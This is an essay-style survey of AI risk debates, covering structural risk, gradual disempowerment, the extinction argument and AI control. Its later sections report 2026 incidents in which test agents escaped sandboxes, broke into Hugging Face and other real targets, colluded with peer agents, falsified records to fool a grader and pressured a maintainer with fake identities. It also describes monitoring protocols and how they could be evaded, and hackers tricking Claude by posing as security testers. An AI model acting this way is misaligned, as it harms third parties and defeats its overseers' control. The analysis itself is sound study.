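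The National Transportation Safety Board finished its inquiry in November 2019. It found that the software had detected Herzberg more than five seconds before the crash but never classified her as a pedestrian, so the commentators had been partly right. It also found that the safety driver had been looking at her phone, and named her inattention as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety management as a contributing one. A more attentive driver would probably have saved Herzberg. But Uber was in a hurry, and would still have been sending out cars that relied on someone paying attention for hours while nothing happened.

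Their other case was the outbreak of the First World War, where it is harder to identify a culprit at the last step. European armies relied on railway timetables so tightly coordinated that governments had to mobilize quickly and completely or not at all. On one well-known interpretation, this helped turn a crisis among mostly defensive and uncertain governments into a general war. The trains worked as designed, and carrying soldiers was not a misuse of them.

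Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledge that historians still argue about the railways. On 1 August 1914 the Kaiser asked to send the whole German army east instead of west, and his chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, told him it was impossible. The general in charge of the railways later insisted he could have done it. If he was right, the timetables constrained the Germans partly because Moltke believed they did, which gives the actor-centred view some support.

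AI could put similar pressure on governments. If it helped navies track missile submarines, a country that feared for its deterrent might escalate first in a crisis, as in Bostrom's Type-2a cases, even if no AI took part in the fighting. Robert Work, a former American deputy defence secretary, said he expected the United States to adopt autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did and gained an advantage from the weapons' speed. An adversary could say the same about the United States. Legislatures and courts can change what firms gain from taking risks, but no higher authority can do this for the great powers.

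### Who is to blame for a structural risk?

"Structural" is a vague category, because incentives contribute to almost any harm. In the post on structural risk, Whittlestone describes the Uber crash as partly an accident and partly a result of bad incentives. In a later comment, one of the post's two writers doubted that the categories were worth using. Things go wrong because of malice, incompetence or incentives, and often all three, so calling a harm "mostly" structural may just be confusing.

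In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023), the AI researcher David Krueger argues that "accident" excuses reckless developers by suggesting that nobody could have foreseen the harm, and that "misuse" suggests a supervillain, when almost nobody wants to destroy the world. He thinks most people are somewhat selfish and will accept some risk to humanity in return for a large personal benefit. He therefore classes the large majority of existential risk from AI as structural, like climate change.

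The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah replied that the word "accident" can assign blame. People call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. "Structural" sounds to Shah as though no particular person or company did anything wrong. Krueger conceded that this was a good point but still preferred "structural", because talk of accidents makes people think that developers only need to be more careful, when competition keeps pushing them to be less careful.

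Another researcher, Steven Byrnes, defended a simpler distinction between an AI that does what its designers wanted and one that does something they never wanted. Newcomers often assume that warnings about AI are about villains, so he finds it useful to have a word for the second case. But he agreed that misuse and accidents do not cover everything. If two countries at war each told an AI to win, and the fighting killed everyone, both systems would have followed their orders, and neither country would have to be a villain.

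Krueger's selfish developer resembles a factory owner who knows that his waste will poison a river. Under a structural explanation, the owner's replacement would probably do the same, but this does not excuse the owner. Someone can accept the explanation and still think that both should go to prison.

### Counting risks by cause

One could try to settle how much harm is intentional by counting risks. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) collects risks that other writers have listed. The March 2026 version contains 1,725 risks from 74 documents, and the researchers had enough information to classify 1,480 of them by cause.

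| Question | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|
| What causes the harm? | An AI system | 42% |
| | People | 38% |
| | Both together, or unclear | 21% |
| Is it intentional? | Yes | 35% |
| | No | 35% |
| | Not specified | about 30% |

The even split doesn't show that the two views are equally right, because it counts how often documents mention risks, not how dangerous the risks are. If fifty documents list privacy violations and one lists human extinction, privacy counts fifty times as much. Slattery and colleagues say they could not record how likely or severe each risk was. They found risks from several AI systems interacting in only 7 per cent of the documents, perhaps because such risks are rare or because most writers haven't thought about them.

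Slattery and colleagues also use "intentional" in an unusual way, for any harm that is an expected result of pursuing a goal. If an employer replaces staff with AI and expects them to struggle, that harm would be intentional even if he regrets it. Harm from an AI that pursued a harmful aim of its own could be intentional too. The 35 per cent is therefore not an estimate of misuse. The question about causes is also hard to apply to competition. If ten firms each cut their testing because the other nine have, people's decisions cause the harm, but none of the ten could have prevented much of it alone.

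### Companies without people

Several writers have described how competition between AI systems, or between the firms that use them, might end in catastrophe. Andrew Critch's best-known story is the "production web", from his 2021 essay *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*. In it, software that helps managers make more profitable decisions turns out to be good enough to do most of their work, and companies that don't use it fall behind. Mostly automated firms then begin to trade with one another, because they can agree on deals faster than people can.

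After a few years these firms supply each other with materials, buildings, energy and robots, and need nothing from human-run businesses. They retire their workers on generous terms and sell the public excellent goods at low prices. Regulators can no longer follow what the firms are doing, and even the firms' own boards cannot tell whether the firms still serve people. Because everyone is better off, nobody can show a court any damage. By the time the firms start using up farmland, water and air that people need to live, nobody can switch them off.

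Critch calls this a "robust agent-agnostic process", meaning that it would continue even if any one participant were replaced. Whittlestone's post describes this as essentially the same idea as structural risk. Replacing all the participants with well-meaning people would also change less than expected, because the managers in the story are mostly decent already. They would have to see the danger while business was still going well and agree among themselves to stop.

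Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had published a similar story in 2019, thought that Critch's story depended on misaligned AI. He reasoned that if each firm's software really served its owners, they would learn from it where things were heading and, like their customers, would not want to die. Critch thought that alignment of this kind would not be enough to get firms to coordinate, since an owner who knows about the danger may still lose to a competitor who carries on.

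In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that competition would also change the systems themselves. Evolution by natural selection requires variation, inheritance of traits, and differences in how many copies each variant leaves. AI systems meet all three conditions. Developers make many versions, build new ones out of old ones, and keep those that customers use most. Hendrycks expects this to favour systems that deceive people, gain influence and resist replacement, if those traits help them spread.

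The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich answered in *The Selfish Machine?* that the selection of AI systems is closer to breeding than to natural selection. Wolves evolved to look after themselves, but people made dogs tame by choosing which ones to breed. As long as people decide which AI systems to copy, they can select for obedience.

This is a good reply to the idea that selection must produce selfish machines, but breeders get only the traits their selection favors, which may not be the ones they want. Farmers who sprayed insecticides bred resistant insects without meaning to, because they killed all the others. If a company discards every AI it catches cheating on its tests, it will keep the honest ones and any that hide their cheating well. Competition makes the problem worse when customers want a useful system today and have no time to find out whether the one they bought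 is honest.

### Gradual disempowerment

Jan Kulveit, Krueger and four colleagues combined these ideas in *Gradual Disempowerment* (January 2025). They argued that people could lose control of civilization without any AI trying to take it. In their view, economies, cultures and states have served human interests reasonably well partly because these systems could not work without people. If AI can do almost everything better and more cheaply, the systems no longer need people, and people lose much of their influence over them.

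Firms need workers, and workers spend their wages on things they want, so production roughly follows human wishes. Around half of the world's income now goes to labour. If AI replaces workers, a firm that keeps them will have higher costs than its rivals and may go out of business. As wages shrink, firms sell to whoever still has money, which could include other automated firms. Managers who insist on understanding each decision also become an expense. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces one such path until people without work can't afford what they need to survive. It classes the process as unintentional, with many agents and no single decisive event.

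Culture has depended on people to create it and pass it on, which has limited how harmful a custom can become. The Shakers, an American religious sect, forbade their members to have children, and only a handful are left. An ideology that AI systems produced and spread would not need healthy followers to survive. AI companions and entertainers could also take up much of the time that people now spend influencing one another.

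States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. In August 1991 Soviet special forces refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup they were supposed to support collapsed. Automated police would not refuse such orders unless somebody had designed them to. A state funded by taxes from AI companies would also have less reason to listen to citizens whose work it did not need.

The closest evidence comes from countries that depend on oil money. Several Gulf monarchies fund their governments largely with it and give their citizens little say. Norway found oil in 1969 and stayed a democracy, so citizens can keep their influence when government money does not come from their work, if they already have strong institutions. But Norway still needs Norwegians to run the hospitals and drive the buses, so it is only a partial test.

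Kulveit and colleagues expect each loss to make the others harder to reverse. Voters might ask the state to protect their jobs, for example, but companies that profit from AI could use their money to influence politicians and public opinion. The paper's most contested claim is that making each AI do what its designer intends would not be enough to prevent this. People need a lot of land, food and energy, so a civilization that no longer took account of them might eventually let them die out. Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a plausible plan for stopping the process.

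Under the substitution test, good intentions could prevent much of this harm, because well-meaning rulers might go on looking after citizens they did not need. But rulers' need for workers and soldiers has given people some protection even when the rulers cared nothing for them. If technology removed that need, the public would depend much more on whether the people in charge were kind, so a technology can make the actor-centred view more accurate.

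### Owners, voters and honest advisers

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a detailed reply, accepts much of this but denies that everyone would lose power. It argues that even if wages disappear, people will still own shares, land and companies. All income goes to human owners if AI systems own no property, and if they do earn money, governments can tax more than half of it and give it to people. But only a small fraction of people own much capital, so the essay expects a different danger, a severe concentration of wealth and power among a few people.

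Much depends on whether machines own any capital. Suppose that AI-run firms with no human owner have 1 per cent of the world's capital, earn 10 per cent a year and reinvest all of it, while people also earn 10 per cent but spend half of that. The machines' share would pass 50 per cent after about a century. If they start with no capital and the law prevents them from acquiring any, their share stays at zero. According to the essay, there is no apparent reason why competition would push people to give machines property, since an owner can let AI manage his money without giving it away.

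Human owners would also be customers. AI might produce nearly all films, books and advice, but people with money would decide which to pay for. The essay adds that people exploited by AI will visibly do badly, while others will copy those who are flourishing. This is plausible for harms that show quickly but less convincing for slow ones, since cigarettes were popular for decades before most smokers knew that they were harmful.

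The essay's best argument is that only a few dozen people run the leading states and AI companies, so they ought to be able to reach an agreement. If their AI is aligned, they can ask it whether their rivalry is about to make them lose everything, and it will tell them. The essay puts the chance that all humans lose power despite aligned AI at about a tenth of the chance of extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. This is a guess, as the word "rough" in its opening line suggests, but Kulveit and colleagues do seem to need to explain why such well-informed people would continue their rivalry.

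One explanation is that leaders may not act on the advice. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has given governments honest and fairly clear warnings since 1990, yet yearly emissions of carbon dioxide from fossil fuels have risen by more than half. The essay imagines about twenty AI companies competing for customers who increasingly like to hear that all is well. In this scenario, some people still want the truth, but others treat their warnings as an attack. "Aligned" can also mean that an AI does what its developer wants, and a voter who asks such an AI about its developer's political power may not get a good answer.

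The essay also argues that a slow danger leaves time to respond, and that much of the work can wait until people understand the problem better. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, doubts that the process would stay gradual. He studied *Gradual Disempowerment* and a similar account by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which many smaller harms from AI build up until society collapses. He found that both include feedback that makes things worse but none that slows the decline. Their societies slide towards disaster "without meaningful opposition", whereas people have usually resisted machines they saw as a threat.

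Jedlička argues that the mere expectation of very powerful AI could set off conflicts large enough to change the course of AI development. He calls such an upheaval a "social singularity". A sound bank can fail in a similar way, if enough customers expect it to fail and withdraw their money. He considers the gradual accounts a form of technological determinism, a charge historians have also made against theories like Dafoe's.

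The criticism is fair in that the paper gives opposition too small a part, but Kulveit and colleagues do not ignore it. They expect competitors to displace those who resist. Opposition can also fail, or do much damage without stopping anything. English textile workers smashed machines from 1811, and Parliament responded with soldiers and the death penalty. Workers later won shorter hours and safer factories, partly by going on strike. A strike hurts employers only while they need the strikers, so people who hoped to resist AI by striking would have to start before it could replace them.

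## 2023 to 2026: the claim that advanced AI is fatal whoever builds it

Kulveit and colleagues worry about machines that mostly do what their owners ask, but an older worry is that machines will do something else. Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control in machines and animals), described this worry in the journal *Science* in 1960. A program had already learned to beat its author at draughts, so Wiener saw no reason to expect that people would always understand what their machines were doing. Machines also act too fast for people to check every step. He argued that if people cannot stop a machine once it has started, they had better be quite sure that the purpose they gave it is the one they really want.

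In 1965 the British statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at all intellectual work could design a better machine, because designing machines is itself intellectual work. That machine could then design a better one still, a process Good called an intelligence explosion. He thought the first machine of this kind would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough" to tell them how to control it.

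Bostrom turned these worries into two theses in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). The orthogonality thesis is that abilities and goals are independent, so a machine will not become kind just by becoming clever. The instrumental convergence thesis is that some intermediate goals help with almost any final one. A machine built to prove theorems and a machine built to make money would both achieve more with extra computers, and less if somebody switched them off. As Vold and Harris explain, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro had described similar "drives" in 2008, including self-improvement, and expected them to appear in any advanced system unless its designers counteracted them.

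A small calculation shows why the second thesis is plausible. Suppose a machine can either let people switch it off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among nine others. If its goal ranks the ten outcomes at random, the top-ranked outcome will require staying on nine times in ten. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a more general result in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). But a developer who trains a machine to switch off on request is not choosing its goal at random, and Turner later warned against reading the theorem as a forecast about trained systems.

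Vold and Harris combine the two theses into a formal argument that it is possible to build an AI that threatens humanity's existence. This is a much weaker claim than that any sufficiently advanced AI would kill everyone.

### Five premises

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the stronger claim that if any group anywhere builds a superintelligence with anything like present techniques, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die" (quoted in Lawfare). They run the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organization that has studied the problem for more than twenty years. Yudkowsky called for a worldwide halt to advanced AI in *Time* in March 2023, and he and Soares set out their case at length in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025).

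The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* counts three explicit premises in the book and two implicit ones, and finds that it proves a fair bit less than it states. Set out in full, the case runs roughly as follows:

1. People can build a machine far better than humanity at nearly all mental work, and somebody will unless governments prevent it.
2. Present training does not reliably produce the goals that developers intend. (This premise makes the builder's intentions irrelevant.)
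3. Few of the goals that a machine might end up with instead are best served by leaving people alive.
4. A machine with such a goal would defeat humanity.
5. People cannot learn from their mistakes here, because they would not survive the first serious one.

If the second premise is true, a kind developer and a cruel one who use the same methods both get a machine with goals that neither chose. A kind developer would refuse to start if they believed the argument, but would otherwise go ahead, thinking they were doing nothing wrong.

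Someone who gives each premise an 80 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give the conclusion about 33 per cent. To be 95 per cent sure of the conclusion, they would need to be about 99 per cent sure of each premise. Critics can therefore reject the book's certainty and still be worried, because a one-in-three chance of a fatal outcome is far too high to accept.

The Argument suggests that many people feel calm because they doubt the first premise and do not really believe anyone can or will build such a machine. Vold and Harris report some better reasons for doubt. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio once speculated that all minds might hit a "wall of complexity", where problems get harder faster than minds get better. He has since become one of the best-known people warning about AI. The philosopher David Chalmers pointed out that a machine might find further improvements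 not worth the effort, or lack the resources to make them.

These are good objections to an unlimited intelligence explosion, but the premise requires only a machine well beyond human ability. A human brain runs on about 20 watts and has to fit through a birth canal, so it would be surprising if its abilities were close to the physical limit. According to Lawfare's summary, Yudkowsky and Soares also point out that aeroplanes and rockets seemed unattainable although physics permitted them. These arguments are convincing that such a machine is possible, but they don't establish when anyone will build one or whether present methods will be enough.

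### You do not get what you train for

Yudkowsky and Soares say that AI systems are "grown, not crafted". To make a language model, engineers start with billions of numbers, and a computer adjusts these little by little until the model's answers score well. The engineers can measure the answers, but they don't write the model's goals into it and have no reliable way to read those goals from the numbers. Many different goals could produce the same good behaviour in training and quite different behaviour later.

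The book compares training with evolution. Our ancestors needed calories, and evolution gave them a taste for sweetness, which led them to ripe fruit. Nobody who had watched only the ancestors would have predicted that their descendants would invent sucralose, which is sweet but has almost no calories.

Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, thinks this comparison is misleading. In *Evolution Provides No Evidence for the Sharp Left Turn* (2023), he argued that evolution selected genes and could not correct what a brain learned during its life, whereas developers correct a model millions of times as it learns. *Counting Arguments Provide No Evidence for AI Doom* (2024), which he wrote with Nora Belrose, disputes the idea that bad goals are likely because there are so many of them. A model that has learned the right answers to some yes-or-no questions could answer ten new ones in 1,024 ways, only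 one of which is entirely right. By counting alone, we would expect it to do no better than chance, but trained models often do very well on new questions.

The reply is that models do well on new questions that resemble the ones they were trained on. Developers could not safely give a machine a real chance to seize control during training, so nobody can know beforehand how what it learned will carry over when it has that chance.

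In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the model then gave disturbing answers about 20 per cent of the time, saying for example that AI should enslave people. This did not happen when the training examples made clear that the user wanted flawed code for a class. The result supports Yudkowsky and Soares because the researchers had not tried to produce a malevolent model. But it also helps their critics, because the model seems to have picked up something like a general character from narrow training, and good character may spread in the same way.

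The second premise is therefore well supported as long as it means only "not reliably". The philosopher William MacAskill objected in a 2025 review that the book conflates imperfect alignment with catastrophic misalignment. Parents cannot reliably shape their children as they intend either, yet few children become murderers. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because children resemble their parents in ways that a machine need not, and no child has been able to overpower everyone else.

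### Would it leave people alone?

Earth intercepts about one part in two billion of the Sun's light, so a machine that could build anywhere in the solar system would lose almost nothing by leaving the planet to people. Christiano, who led alignment work at OpenAI before founding his own research group, has argued that even slight concern for people might be enough to save them.

Yudkowsky answered this in a 2024 essay with the example of Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire. If Arnault has $170 billion, the same share of his fortune is about $77. He would hardly notice losing it, but that alone won't make him give it to a stranger. The machine would likewise have to care at least slightly, and Yudkowsky sees no reason why it should.

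The disagreement is mainly about whether training leaves that trace. Language models learn from a vast amount of human writing, much of which shows people caring about one another, so some trace seems more likely than not. But it might take a form that people would hate. A machine could be fond of something only roughly like a human being and make that instead. It could also destroy civilization but let some people survive, which would refute the book's title and still be a planetary catastrophe.

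### Capability and power

The fourth premise is that the machine would win. Yudkowsky and Soares compare it to a chess program, which will beat a human champion even though nobody can predict its moves. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* accuses them of building their conclusion into the definition of intelligence. The objection has some merit. If "intelligence" means skill at steering the world towards a goal, then a superintelligence wins by definition, and the question is whether one can exist in a laboratory's computers. The chess comparison also assumes that both sides start with equal forces and are free to use them, which may not be true of a conflict between an AI and humanity.

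Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, developed the best version of this objection in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish capability from power, the ability to change one's surroundings. People today can do far more than people ten thousand years ago, although their brains are much the same, because they have tools, institutions and one another. An AI that surpassed any single person would still face people with AI tools. It would also need somebody to give it access to money, machines and networks.

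Narayanan and Kapoor expect that access to come slowly, because a hospital or a power company will not hand over control until a system has worked reliably on less important tasks. A system that badly misunderstood its instructions would fail at those tasks first. They recommend methods that engineers already use, such as monitoring, automatic cut-offs and giving each program only the access it needs. They do not think safety should depend only on developers giving a model the right goals.

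Their argument works best for an AI whose mistakes are visible. If a system behaved well during its trial period to gain more access, its good record would be a reason for suspicion as well as trust. They also assume that people decide how much power an AI gets, but a system good at breaking into computers can take access that nobody gave it.

### Only one attempt

Yudkowsky and Soares compare building a superintelligence to launching a space probe, which engineers can no longer reach if something goes wrong. They argue that however much developers learn from weaker systems, the first system able to defeat humanity will differ from the earlier ones in that ability. Collier's *More Was Possible* says the book is full of premises that it does not fully explain. The premise about weaker systems needs more explanation than the book gives it. If ability rises in small steps, each system will closely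 resemble the last, and developers may learn a good deal before the stakes become so high.

Some alignment researchers think partial control during those steps could be enough. Buck Shlegeris, who heads Redwood Research, enjoyed most of the book but was more hopeful about what developers could do while their systems were only moderately superhuman. He and Ryan Greenblatt had helped develop AI control, an approach to getting useful work from a model while assuming it may be hostile.

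In *AI Control* (2023), they and two colleagues had GPT-4 write programs and sometimes hide a flaw in them. GPT-3.5, a weaker model that they trusted, rated how suspicious each program looked, and people checked the most suspicious few. In the versions that worked best, the weaker model also rewrote suspicious code. These simple precautions stopped most of the hidden flaws and kept most of GPT-4's usefulness.

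Suppose that a hostile AI needs 50 steps to escape, and that a monitor has a 10 per cent chance of noticing each one. The monitor has only about a 0.5 per cent chance of missing them all, so a poor monitor may be good enough. But if the AI finds one kind of action that the monitor always misses, needing 50 steps gives no more protection than needing one. The researchers' larger hope is that controlled AI systems would do much of the work of aligning their successors. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI too weak to be dangerous is probably too weak for that research, and that people could not judge the work of a stronger one. Nobody has ruled out an AI that is strong enough to do the research but whose work people could still judge.

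According to Astral Codex Ten, the two camps also disagree about which message is more persuasive. MIRI believes the public is tired of cautious language and might respond to a plain warning, while the incrementalists think moderation keeps governments and companies listening. Each side thinks the more persuasive message is the one that matches its honest opinion.

### The attack on Hugging Face

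In July 2026 AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, although nobody had told them to. (An agent is a model that carries out a long task on its own, running programs and deciding what to do next.) OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they got around both restrictions. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model that OpenAI had never meant to release.

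OpenAI invited outside investigators, including Greenblatt, from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and from Redwood. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board they had built, and about 700 took part in the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 per cent quickly joined in. The agents ran programs on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data.

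The agents were trying to pass a test. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board during the incident, and many were impossible because of mistakes in the test. Most agents had already got the right answers by cheating, but they believed that an automatic marker would also check how they had done it. OpenAI says that the search for solutions online was a primary driver of the incident. METR thinks that the agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to find out how the marker worked. OpenAI's marker did not check their methods, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

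The agents' written reasoning shows that they often knew they were exceeding their task. One called the attack "arguably unauthorized" but carried on because it might lead to the solution. Some refused to take part. According to METR, others joined because they expected the group's research into cheating to be useful and because they tended to help their "peers". About 7 per cent of the agents in METR's sample also falsified small parts of the record of their actions, apparently to test ways of deceiving the marker.

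OpenAI lists four kinds of misaligned behaviour among the causes: cheating to earn rewards, persisting with tasks that seemed impossible, communicating without permission and adopting goals from other agents. It also blames its own precautions. The company ran these tests without the safeguards it uses for customers, which in later trials could make attacks on computer systems more than a hundred times rarer. Its system for monitoring the models' reasoning was not running either. OpenAI says the current version of that system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

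An internal OpenAI team noticed forbidden internet use and messages between agents in late May, but the managers who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how significant this was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

METR's report is the best independent evidence, but its scope is limited. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had to rely on AI agents, which were often unreliable, to read most of the transcripts. OpenAI chose the dates they examined and could remove confidential information, though METR says OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions. The investigators did not study how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern or whether the agents would have done something worse. According to The Decoder,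 METR thinks a full inquiry, including into the causes in training, could take weeks or months.

### Anthropic's review and AISI's 122 runs

After OpenAI disclosed the attack, Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude had broken into the systems of three real organizations across six of those runs. That is about one run in 23,500, but this rate is weak evidence of how Claude would usually behave when it can reach real targets.

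Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, a company that helped run the tests, they did have access, and Claude treated real companies as part of the exercise. Opus 4.7, the oldest of the three models, attacked one company in four runs and each time continued after recognizing that the company was real. Mythos 5 noted early on that its plan would be wrong on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation. Its malicious program ran on 15 real computer systems. A newer research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one, but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

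Anthropic considers this closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, and says it saw no evidence that a model was pursuing a goal of its own. The evidence supports that account well for the research model but rather poorly for Opus 4.7. Anthropic had an obvious stake in the conclusion, though it published unflattering details and was discussing an outside review with METR.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had an incident of its own in the same month. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In ten runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. This implies that Mythos 5 misbehaved in nine of its 43 runs, or about 21 per cent. But most of the actions came from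 one agent's long effort, and the runs were not independent because later agents reused what earlier ones had left behind.

In the worst case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused. AISI found no resulting harm. It had opened the internet connection and switched off some of the developers' filters to measure what the models could do at their best. It attributes the agents' behaviour to these choices, poor monitoring, their persistence, and errors that made some tasks look impossible. It adds that agents sometimes behaved this way even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

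The number of known cases has kept growing. Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* reports that Google and Meta also traced unauthorized access by their models to badly configured tests. In late September, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that the leading companies and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. By early October, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity and was searching roughly 50 petabytes of data, according to Reuters' *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity*. The Hugging Face case was still the most severe OpenAI had found. These totals mix serious break-ins with minor events, and outsiders can check few of them. Manifold Security, an AI security company, listed 59 public incidents. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports that only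 24 per cent came with a full account of the cause.

### Escaped, or let out?

These incidents need two explanations: how the agents were able to act against their developers' intentions, and why they did so. The agents' capability or their developers' carelessness alone is not enough. Anthropic gave its agents the opportunity by mistake, and AISI gave it on purpose. OpenAI's agents created their own opportunity by finding previously unknown flaws, although the company had missed signs that they were trying to do so.

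There is a strong case that carelessness was to blame for the documented incidents. ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI* finds that monitoring and controls were lacking in all of them. The missing precautions were mostly ordinary and might have prevented much of the damage. But safeguards can make attacks rarer without eliminating them. Suppose, for illustration, that one run in a hundred would lead to an attack, and that safeguards make this a hundred times rarer. In 20,000 runs, we should still expect two attacks on average, with about an 86 per cent chance of at least one.

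AISI's incident also comes close to a real substitution test. AISI exists to find dangers of this kind and, unlike OpenAI, has no product to launch or competitor to beat. That did not stop its agents from deceiving people. The test is only partial, because AISI was using models that commercial companies had trained while competing with one another.

AISI's own explanation shows how the two readings are compatible. AISI says that open internet access was an acceptable risk with earlier models, but that it did not reconsider this quickly enough as the models improved. The testers were no less careful than before, but the same precautions became inadequate because the models were more capable. Perrow might have called the OpenAI case a normal accident because many small failures combined in it, although the model, unlike the reactors he studied, looked for ways around its safety systems.

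The security expert Bruce Schneier calls such conduct "genie behavior" in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026), a name that fits Wiener's warning. People had asked the models to pass a test, and the models tried to pass it by almost any means. This supports the second premise, at least for these models under these conditions. Instrumental convergence also has some support, since OpenAI found that some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting access and information that might be useful to the group. But other agents volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own runs, which would be surprising if they had a strong drive for self-preservation.

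None of this shows that advanced AI would cause extinction. The agents were pursuing a test score, and no report describes an attempt to kill or injure anyone. They ran on OpenAI's computers, and much of their activity stopped when large batches of runs ended on 12 July. Premises three to five concern a machine with lasting goals of its own, no use for people and the means to defeat them, and the incidents provide very little evidence about such a machine. Carelessness doesn't show that advanced AI is that dangerous either. A company that is sloppy with a routine test might take much more care over a system it believed could kill everyone. Even if it didn't, its carelessness would lead to extinction only if the system were that dangerous.

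The investigators did not find out how far the agents would have gone, though, so the incidents are not reassuring. OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" and paused some of its training. One of the METR and Redwood investigators, giving a personal opinion in Planned Obsolescence, agreed that it was a major warning but thought it might be the last one people get. More capable agents might hide their plans better. The July agents wrote theirs in plain words, partly because they seem to have assumed that the marker would read their actions but not their reasoning.

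## 2023 to 2026: the claim that the danger lies in who controls AI

On 30 May 2023, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic and many leading researchers called in a one-sentence statement for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Some critics of the extinction argument replied that people would do serious harm with AI on purpose well before AI did any by itself. In July 2026, AI agents attacked Hugging Face without anyone telling them to.

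Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) replied in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* that whatever damage people feared from a rogue AI was far more likely to come first from a "rogue human" with AI's help. This is plausible, because a person can supply what the AI still lacks, such as money, patience or a pair of hands. The argument is weaker for extinction, because hardly anyone wants that, as Torres found, while an AI might cause it as a side effect of something else.

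Lazar and colleagues also argued from history that the greatest risks come from people who use technology to gather wealth and power. They thought the company heads who had signed the statement were in the best position to do this, and that the regulations these executives wanted would protect their lead. They distrusted people who wished to profit from bringing fire and "be trusted as the firefighters". The suspicion is fair, but it isn't evidence about whether AI is dangerous. Many of the signatories were academics with no company to protect.

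They also presented the signatories with a dilemma. If the signatories believed that existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, they should have shut down their data centres and handed everything to governments. If they thought the danger depended on some future scientific advance, the harms AI was already causing should come first. This dilemma leaves out a danger that is several years away and takes several years to prepare for. Lazar and colleagues did allow such risks some part in the discussion, and thought that institutions able to deal with present harms would be better placed to deal with later ones. MINT Lab's *Response to Statement on Existential Risk*, a notice from Lazar's research group, states more boldly than the essay that the risk comes from the people in a position to control AI and not directly from AI.

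### The espionage campaign of 2025

In the hacking campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, the danger came from the people directing the AI. According to the company, hackers it linked to the Chinese state told Claude they worked for a security firm and were testing clients' defences. They split the job into small tasks that each looked innocent. Claude then searched the targets' networks for weaknesses, wrote programs to exploit them, tried stolen passwords and sorted the data it found. The hackers stepped in at perhaps four to six points in each attack, mainly to approve the next stage.

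Claude did not choose the targets, so there would have been no campaign if well-meaning people had been in the hackers' place. But the model reduced the number of people such a campaign needs. If it really did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, each hacker could do as much as five to ten could before.

Outsiders could confirm very little of this. Anthropic did not name the victims or explain how it had traced the hackers to the Chinese state, and it left out the technical details, such as network addresses, that other security teams use to check a report. Security researchers complained about these omissions, and some doubted that the hackers had got so much more out of the model than they could themselves. Anthropic also had to correct a statement that Claude had made thousands of requests per second; it had made thousands in total, often several a second. A few days before Anthropic's report,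 Google had reported that hackers it linked to China got help from its Gemini model by claiming to be in a hacking contest, which makes Anthropic's account more believable but does not confirm it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026 that AI had already led attacks for state espionage, but he was not an independent source.

If the account is broadly right, Lazar and colleagues got the order correct, at least for break-ins. The hackers were at work in September 2025, about ten months before the agents attacked Hugging Face. That gap is shorter than the phrase "a much earlier stage" in their essay might suggest.

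### Who chooses the direction of technology

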